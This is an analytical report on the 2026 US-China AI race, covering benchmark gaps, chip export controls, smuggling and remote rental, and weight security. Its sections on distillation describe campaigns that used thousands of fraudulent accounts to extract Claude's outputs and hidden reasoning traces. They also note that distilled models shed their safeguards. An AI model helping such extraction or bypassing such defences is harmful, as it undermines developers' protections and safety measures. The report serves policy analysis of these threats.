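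CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time.

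CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a similar comparison by Britain's AISI, which covers only hacking and uses 70 tests of narrow skills.

| Who estimated it | Period | Chinese models | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
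| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | May 2026 | DeepSeek's own | 12 to 18 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

The lead seems to have shrunk in the first half of 2026. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January.

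When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, some analysts concluded that the United States had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes. K3 also cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

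Government testers found a much larger gap a week later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tests, while the best American models did so in about 20. Both results can be right, because Arena's voters mostly compare single answers, whereas one serious mistake can ruin a long attack.

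Even the lead in months depends on how it is counted, because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely get identical scores. Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores 50, and American models scored 48 in April and 54 in August. Counting from the April model gives a lead of eight months, and counting from the August one gives four. Counting from the point where a line between the two American scores reaches 50 gives nearly seven. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit lines, and CAISI also does this for its chart of the two countries.

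### Why the results differ

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, while CAISI found that it matched one about eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%.

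Developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on public tests or very similar questions. They also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. CAISI is a US government body, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which suggests that it ran the model fairly.

Gaps expressed as percentages are harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet by 8 December the best Chinese model scored 28% below the best American one on the index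 kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Task difficulty can explain much of this, because an index full of easy questions will show near parity between models that are far apart on hard ones. By CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On easy tasks that V4 Pro completes 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time, a gap of less than five percentage points. On tasks that V4 Pro completes half the time, the gap would be 43 points.

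In January, Artificial Analysis measured a gap of only 4 points between the best American and Chinese models. In October it introduced a harder index, with more private questions and more than half the weight on long tasks that a model must complete by itself. The gap on the new index was 12 points at first and 18 about six weeks later, according to Huxiu's *Chinese Models All Fall out of the Top 10* (2026). The best American score had risen by 7 points, to 65, and the best Chinese score by 1, to 47. The January gap can't be fairly compared with the later ones because it was measured on the old index, but the new index is probably the better guide to a contest over superintelligence. On its test of autonomous research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

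Chinese models have also lost some of their price advantage. In April, V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 a task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per word can still cost more per task if it uses far more words.

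Comparisons of public models also omit models that laboratories have not released to the public. CAISI's April chart, for example, left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview because only selected partners could use it. If American laboratories held back their best models for three months while Chinese ones released theirs immediately, a public lead of eight months would mean an actual lead of eleven. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models proprietary, which would make the error smaller.

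The American lead was probably four to eight months in mid-2026, and it has grown since. In late November, Parekh estimated it at nine months.

None of these numbers measures how well China would do by itself. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with Chinese compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and copied models. They argue that anyone who wants to slow American development should ask what would happen to the gap if America slowed down. The answer depends on the resources each country controls.

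### Chips, money, electricity and people

American companies have far more chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that puts Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate is based on the two companies' product plans and matches figures that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, calculated in December 2025.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who worked on technology in Trump's White House, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the American total of about 6.9 million. The estimates differ partly because McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while the Institute for Progress compares it with the whole American industry. Both are forecasts by supporters of strict controls,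 and Huawei does not publish its output. But unless the forecasts are wrong by a factor of ten or more, Huawei's output will be far below America's.

China's laboratories have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Huxiu reports an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have compute equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

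American companies also have much more money. According to the AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in one year, while Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. But Chinese companies are finding it easier to raise capital. Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power to run inefficient chips. In 2025 Huawei connected 384 of its processors into one system that outperformed Nvidia's best 72-chip system of the time but used about four times the power. Cheap electricity helps China get more out of mediocre chips, but China still has to make or buy them, and each Huawei system needs more than five times as many as Nvidia's.

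The two countries are closer in talent, and their talent pools overlap. A 2022 survey by the think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of leading AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and that many of them worked in the United States. But Chinese laboratories no longer depend on people with American experience. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

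### How much time a chip advantage buys

A rough calculation can convert these differences in compute into years. It assumes that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty, and that both countries double their stock of chips each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute needs L years to reach the leader's present position, where 6^L = R, so L = ln R / ln 6.

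| Leader's advantage in compute | Predicted lead |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times (Parrack's estimate for leading laboratories) | 8 months |
| 5 times (OpenAI or Anthropic against ByteDance) | 11 months |
| 9 times (the United States against China) | 15 months |
| 36 times (OpenAI or Anthropic against DeepSeek) | 24 months |

DeepSeek was about eight months behind in April, far less than the last row predicts, even if its compute disadvantage was smaller then. Good engineering and copying may each explain part of the difference. American laboratories also use many of their chips to serve customers, so their advantage in research is smaller than their advantage in hardware. The calculation omits this and assumes that new methods reach China immediately.

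It also suggests that Washington would have to cut Chinese compute by about 45% to stretch an eight-month lead to 12 months, and by about 91% to stretch it to 24 months. The lower end of Anthropic's target therefore looks possible with better enforcement, but the upper end would require China to lose nearly all its access to foreign chips or the United States to build much faster. If AI sped up progress to 36-fold a year, every lead in the table would be half as long, although each month of lead would represent more progress.

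### How the controls work

To determine whether a chip is controlled, an exporter first calculates its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also apply to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if that performance is high enough relative to the chip's area, which stops designers from avoiding the controls by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones.

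The exporter then checks where the chip is going and who will control it. China is under an American arms embargo, and a company headquartered there counts as Chinese even if its data centre is in Malaysia. Some companies, including Huawei, are on a separate list of customers who need a licence for a much wider range of goods. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including practically all of TSMC's advanced chips.

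Other controls stop China from making equivalent chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict many older tools. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer several times with older machines, but this is slow and spoils more chips. Anthropic wants to stop foreign engineers from servicing those machines. Ending that service would hurt China sooner than a ban on selling it new machines.

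Another bottleneck is *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Without it, a fast AI chip is idle much of the time. South Korean firms and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted sales to China in December 2024, and Anthropic considers China's inability to make it in large quantities one of the main limits on Huawei's output.

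### From the first controls to the H200

The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise almost as good as the restricted chips. A year later the Commerce Department stopped those sales by restricting powerful chips regardless of connection speed. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but excellent memory. It was poor for training large models but very good for running them.

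In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. But in April it had gone further than Biden on China by requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, which led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion.

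In July the administration changed its mind and promised to grant H20 licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia also hoped to sell the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest design. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. With B30As, a Chinese laboratory could have built a training cluster equal to an American one for about 20% more money.

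Trump did not allow Nvidia to sell the B30A to China. But on 8 December 2025 he announced that it could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned this into a licensing rule, which limited a supplier's sales to China to half of what it sold in the United States.

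On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s worth $160 million. The two announcements gave American companies reason to wonder whether the government considered these chips a danger or a source of revenue.

### The rule on remote access

American export law covers the sale of chips but not their rental. This left a large gap in the controls for four years, because a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could use one in Singapore over the internet. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by regulating the chips in the data centre. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

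An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, less than 4% of the compute Liang said DeepSeek had. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

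The rule also applies when an operator that already has the chips starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies affected by the rule, thinks some of the government's claims about those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

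Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the American government fears that companies there will divert the chips to China. Most companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the deal, so an American cloud company could expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

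Exporters are responsible only for what they know, and a Chinese customer can use a local company to conceal its identity. Enforcement will depend heavily on whether officials can find out who really uses a data centre.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have clearly obtained large numbers of restricted chips, though the scale is hard to measure. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

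*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher total. It reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Even if they were all old H100s, they would provide more computing power than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

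The most damaging case for Nvidia concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought its chips. The case contributed to a crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang and reinstated him 11 days later, after hearing from senior US officials. He then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, is accused of being a Chinese spy. In his prepared remarks, Jensen Huang said that he had not believed she was one and that the government had never warned him about her. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the hearing, estimates that $10 billion worth of sanctioned Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands. The chips in SemiAnalysis's total would be worth at least twice that.

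Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them and, until November, often legal. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same facilities help Chinese companies find customers. The US government wanted foreign data centres to use American chips but did not ensure that they would run American models.

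### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence in favor of the controls comes from Chinese executives. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek would train larger models if it had the resources. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge" and did not think imports would hold back China's own industry. Feith says leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also complained publicly about shortages.

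These executives want more chips, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem. But they admit it even though they also have a reason to reassure customers and shareholders that they can compete.

The strongest evidence that chip controls may not preserve the American lead is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek released R1, because investors thought good AI might need fewer chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories put more effort into efficiency largely because they had to. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but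 that analysts did not think this was the only explanation for the companies' progress.

Efficiency gains help a laboratory with more chips at least as much as one with fewer. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, a laboratory with nine times the chips can still train nine times as many models. The method would narrow the gap only if the American laboratory failed to adopt it, which is less likely because DeepSeek publishes a great deal of its work. Chinese laboratories' ability to keep up is more plausibly explained by chips getting past the controls and by following being easier than leading.

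Nvidia's main argument against a ban is about its longer-term effects. Huang says China is "right behind us" in chips, and that a ban gives Huawei a protected market, leads Chinese programmers to write for Huawei's hardware and deprives American companies of money for research. China would also have more to lose in a crisis if it depended on American chips. Nvidia would gain billions from the sales, but the argument is serious. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, and Huawei is now central to China's AI industry.

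Anthropic correctly replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. However, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia until they couldn't rely on it. A better reply is that Huawei is limited by production capacity rather than demand. As long as it can sell every chip it makes, each H200 sold to China adds to Chinese compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Huang's argument becomes stronger once Chinese factories can expand, because a guaranteed market would then encourage investment in tools, memory and software.

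The dispute therefore depends on when superintelligence might arrive. If it is two or three years away, China's shortage of chips now matters much more than Huawei's position in 2035. But controls could give the United States only a temporary advantage and create a permanent competitor if superintelligence is 15 years away. Supporters of controls tend to expect powerful AI soon, and Huang has opposed slowing down AI, so both positions are consistent with their holders' other views.

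Alternating between blocking and allowing chip sales may be the worst policy. A Chinese cloud company that loses access to Nvidia's H20 chip in April and regains it in July has good reason to invest in Huawei while still buying all the American chips it can. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group compares bargaining over the controls with enforcing them strictly, and considers a path between the two more likely than either.

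### China's own restrictions

Beijing has sometimes refused chips that Washington allowed. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 customs officers held up Nvidia's H200, though Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved some purchases. These refusals undermine the hope that American sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because Chinese officials understand the risk of dependence. They seem to want enough American chips for their best laboratories but not so many that Huawei loses its market.

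China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made from them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it could not get magnets. In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider rules, which would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material and required individual review of uses in advanced chips.

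Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each side suspended its latest restrictions for a year. The suspended American rule would have extended export controls to companies at least half owned by companies already on the US list. Any American plan to double the lead through tighter controls must allow for such retaliation, since China can hurt American car makers and arms manufacturers long before it can replace Nvidia.

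In October 2026 China also proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

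The United States would lose little at first, because American laboratories lead in most of these technologies. Chinese companies might be more affected. A Chinese company that wanted to run an unreleased model in Malaysia could need Beijing's permission to send it there and would depend on an American licence for the chips.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies control, at home and abroad. Estimates of smuggling alone differ severalfold. Better records from exporters and data centres would help, as would chips that report their own location. Researchers would also need to know how much of that computing power Chinese laboratories use to train new models rather than serve customers.

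The November rule is a partial test of whether chip controls can preserve the American lead. Large models take months to plan and train, so the rule's effects should begin to show in Chinese models released from about mid-2027. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind on a fixed set of private tests, the controls are probably working. If they stay six to nine months behind with much less foreign compute, their own chips and methods are better than most American analysts believe.

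Washington and the American laboratories acted against chip smuggling, remote chip rental and the copying of American models in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which measure mattered. The best way to separate their effects is to compare companies. Alibaba and ByteDance, which trained in Southeast Asia, should slow down more under the remote-access rule than a laboratory that already had its chips in China. If they all slow down equally, the more likely cause is that they can no longer copy American models.

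It will take longer to test Huang's argument. If he is right, Huawei and its suppliers will expand faster under strict controls than they would have otherwise. The best measure is how many working processors they produce with enough high-bandwidth memory to run them, which is hard to judge from announcements of new chips. If Huawei were still producing 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028, it would be hard to argue that the controls had created a rival. A rise to 20% would suggest that they had given the United States a few more years but helped to create a rival.

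## How a lead can be lost through copying, theft and open release

Chip controls limit the models Chinese laboratories can build, but do not stop them from drawing on existing ones. A laboratory that is behind can train on the answers of the leader's models, steal the leader's models or methods, download a released model, hire experienced staff or read papers. The most valuable thing to obtain is a model's *weights*, the file of learned numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the file can run the model.

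| Channel | How soon the follower benefits | How much of the gap it closes | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Days | All of it, until the leader's next model | The method for building the next model |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Days | All of the gap to that model, which is rarely the leader's best | The same |
| Training on a model's answers | Weeks to months | Much of it, in the skills the answers display | Safeguards, and whatever the leader has not released |
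| Stealing research methods | Months | Part of it, but for every later model too | Compute |
| Hiring experienced staff | Months to years | Part of it | Compute, and whatever the recruits did not work on |
| Reading published research | Months | Little, if the leader keeps its best methods secret | The unpublished details |

### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the student until it answers similarly. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

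The teacher model's written reasoning is its most useful output for training a student model. A student learns little from seeing only that the answer to an algebra problem is 42, but a page of correct working shows it a method it can use on other problems. American laboratories therefore hide the exact reasoning and give customers a summary. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact reasoning beat those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

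In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training the same mid-sized model in two ways. After a great deal of practice by trial and error, the model scored 47% on a difficult American school mathematics exam. When it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, it scored 73%, close to R1's own 80%. Copying R1 was much cheaper than practice and worked better, at least for a model of that size.

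A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't get the teacher's weights, training data or methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much compute the copier has. No one can copy a model this way without access to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no attempts to copy the company's Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

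Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, does not copy safeguards. A model that learns programming from Claude's answers does not also learn when to refuse. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for almost everything.

Some Chinese laboratories went beyond imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades by trial and error. A model trained this way can in principle surpass the model that grades it, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

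### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of getting around this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. In September Anthropic named seven companies.

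| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
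| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned. An AI agent may need hundreds of exchanges to finish one programming task, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Even so, 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is about 15 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the replies as output from its Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police database, as well as requests that exposed passwords for a Russian government system. Chinese companies were therefore sending state secrets to an American company in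 order to copy its product, which gives Beijing its own reason to stop them.

Other American laboratories made similar accusations. TechInformed reports that OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek in February, and that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, which began in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI linked part of this effort to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

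### Washington's response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the government would help companies identify campaigns and build defences, and would look for ways to punish offenders (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). He conceded that the copies, though far cheaper, do not fully match the originals (The Signal, *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology*, 2026). The memo named no company (Defense One, 2026), but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested that it could still complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

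The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, officials would assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and could sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Anthropic has also asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests its lawyers are unsure whether current law prohibits them.

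In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with Beijing's knowledge.

Parts of this warning are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. They may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025, but then their dates are wrong. They also list an open-weight OpenAI model among those Moonshot used, although its licence lets anyone download and build on it. These mistakes don't refute the main charge, which rests largely on company records that outsiders cannot examine.

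### Is it theft or ordinary practice?

China's foreign ministry called the White House accusation "slander", according to 4o4-ai's summary of an Ars Technica report. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese open models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation common practice and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic named SenseTime in its accusations too. By September Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

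When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages it had collected might contain some text by OpenAI's models. The denial is plausible for R1, but it does not cover the events of 2026.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects on more technical grounds that one model's contribution to another can be impossible to measure. For example, a developer might use an OpenAI model to create examples for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, then use that tool to prepare training data for a large model. Many American developers and universities work this way, so a broad ban could hurt them as well.

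Training on another model's outputs is routine, but using thousands of fake identities and stolen payment cards to get them is not. The American laboratories are also in an awkward position to complain about copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise copying, because it wants tighter chip controls and needs to explain why Chinese models have stayed close despite the existing controls.

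### How many months does copying save?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much development time distillation saves. The three federal agencies say it leads to "significantly shorter" development times but give no figure. CNAS (2026) says it helps China remain "an even faster follower". SCSP warns against assuming that copying caused the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

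Anthropic's target is a US lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks the country could gain by stopping both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. In mid-2026 the lead was about 4 to 8 months, so by Anthropic's estimate the two together save Chinese laboratories 4 to 20 months. That is an upper limit on what distillation saves them, since it accounts for only part of the total.

The volume of data also suggests that distillation plays a limited role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), they would add up to about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 50 times as many. Distillation therefore can't replace the first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. It helps in the later phases, when the model learns to reason and to work as an agent, which are the skills where Chinese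 models are furthest behind. Distillation seems more likely to save a few months than a year or more.

Defences are improving. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Zhipu gave up on copying hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, but then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Laboratories can also buy other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime did, and Martindale thinks this will be harder to stop than direct attacks.

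### Stolen weights and stolen methods

If China stole the weights of the best American model, it could use the model as soon as the file was on suitable chips. The American lead would disappear that day, however long it had been. But China would still run fewer copies than the United States, and it would not know how to build the next model. If Chinese research moved at just over half the American speed, which is Parrack's rough estimate for a laboratory with much less compute, the lead would grow back to nearly six months within a year. It would grow back more slowly if the stolen model could do AI research, because China could use it to speed up its own work.

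Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen weights but stay useful for longer, because weights go out of date and a method can improve every later model. Suppose a secret technique halves the computation needed to train a model, and effective compute otherwise grows sixfold a year, as in the earlier calculation about chips. The technique would then put its owner ln 2 / ln 6 of a year ahead, or between four and five months.

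The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known example of theft shortening a rival's lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied the design for its first test. Historians commonly estimate that this saved a year or two. The theft did not save more time because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium, much as a laboratory with stolen algorithms still has to obtain chips.

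The main AI espionage conviction so far also concerned know-how. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Google's security staff did not notice most of the copying until long after it happened.

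In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology, according to a 2024 New York Times report. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Also in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

### How well do laboratories guard their models?

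*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for rating the security of model weights. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
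| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading spy agencies, in routine operations | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

A model that could decide the balance of power would be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could reach that level yet and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies.

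Laboratories' own statements in 2025 put them well below that level. When Anthropic strengthened its security that May, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers but explicitly excluded governments that specifically target the company, so it was at about SL3 at best. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended SL4 for AI that could fully automate the company's AI research. An April 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI reported that employees at one American laboratory joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

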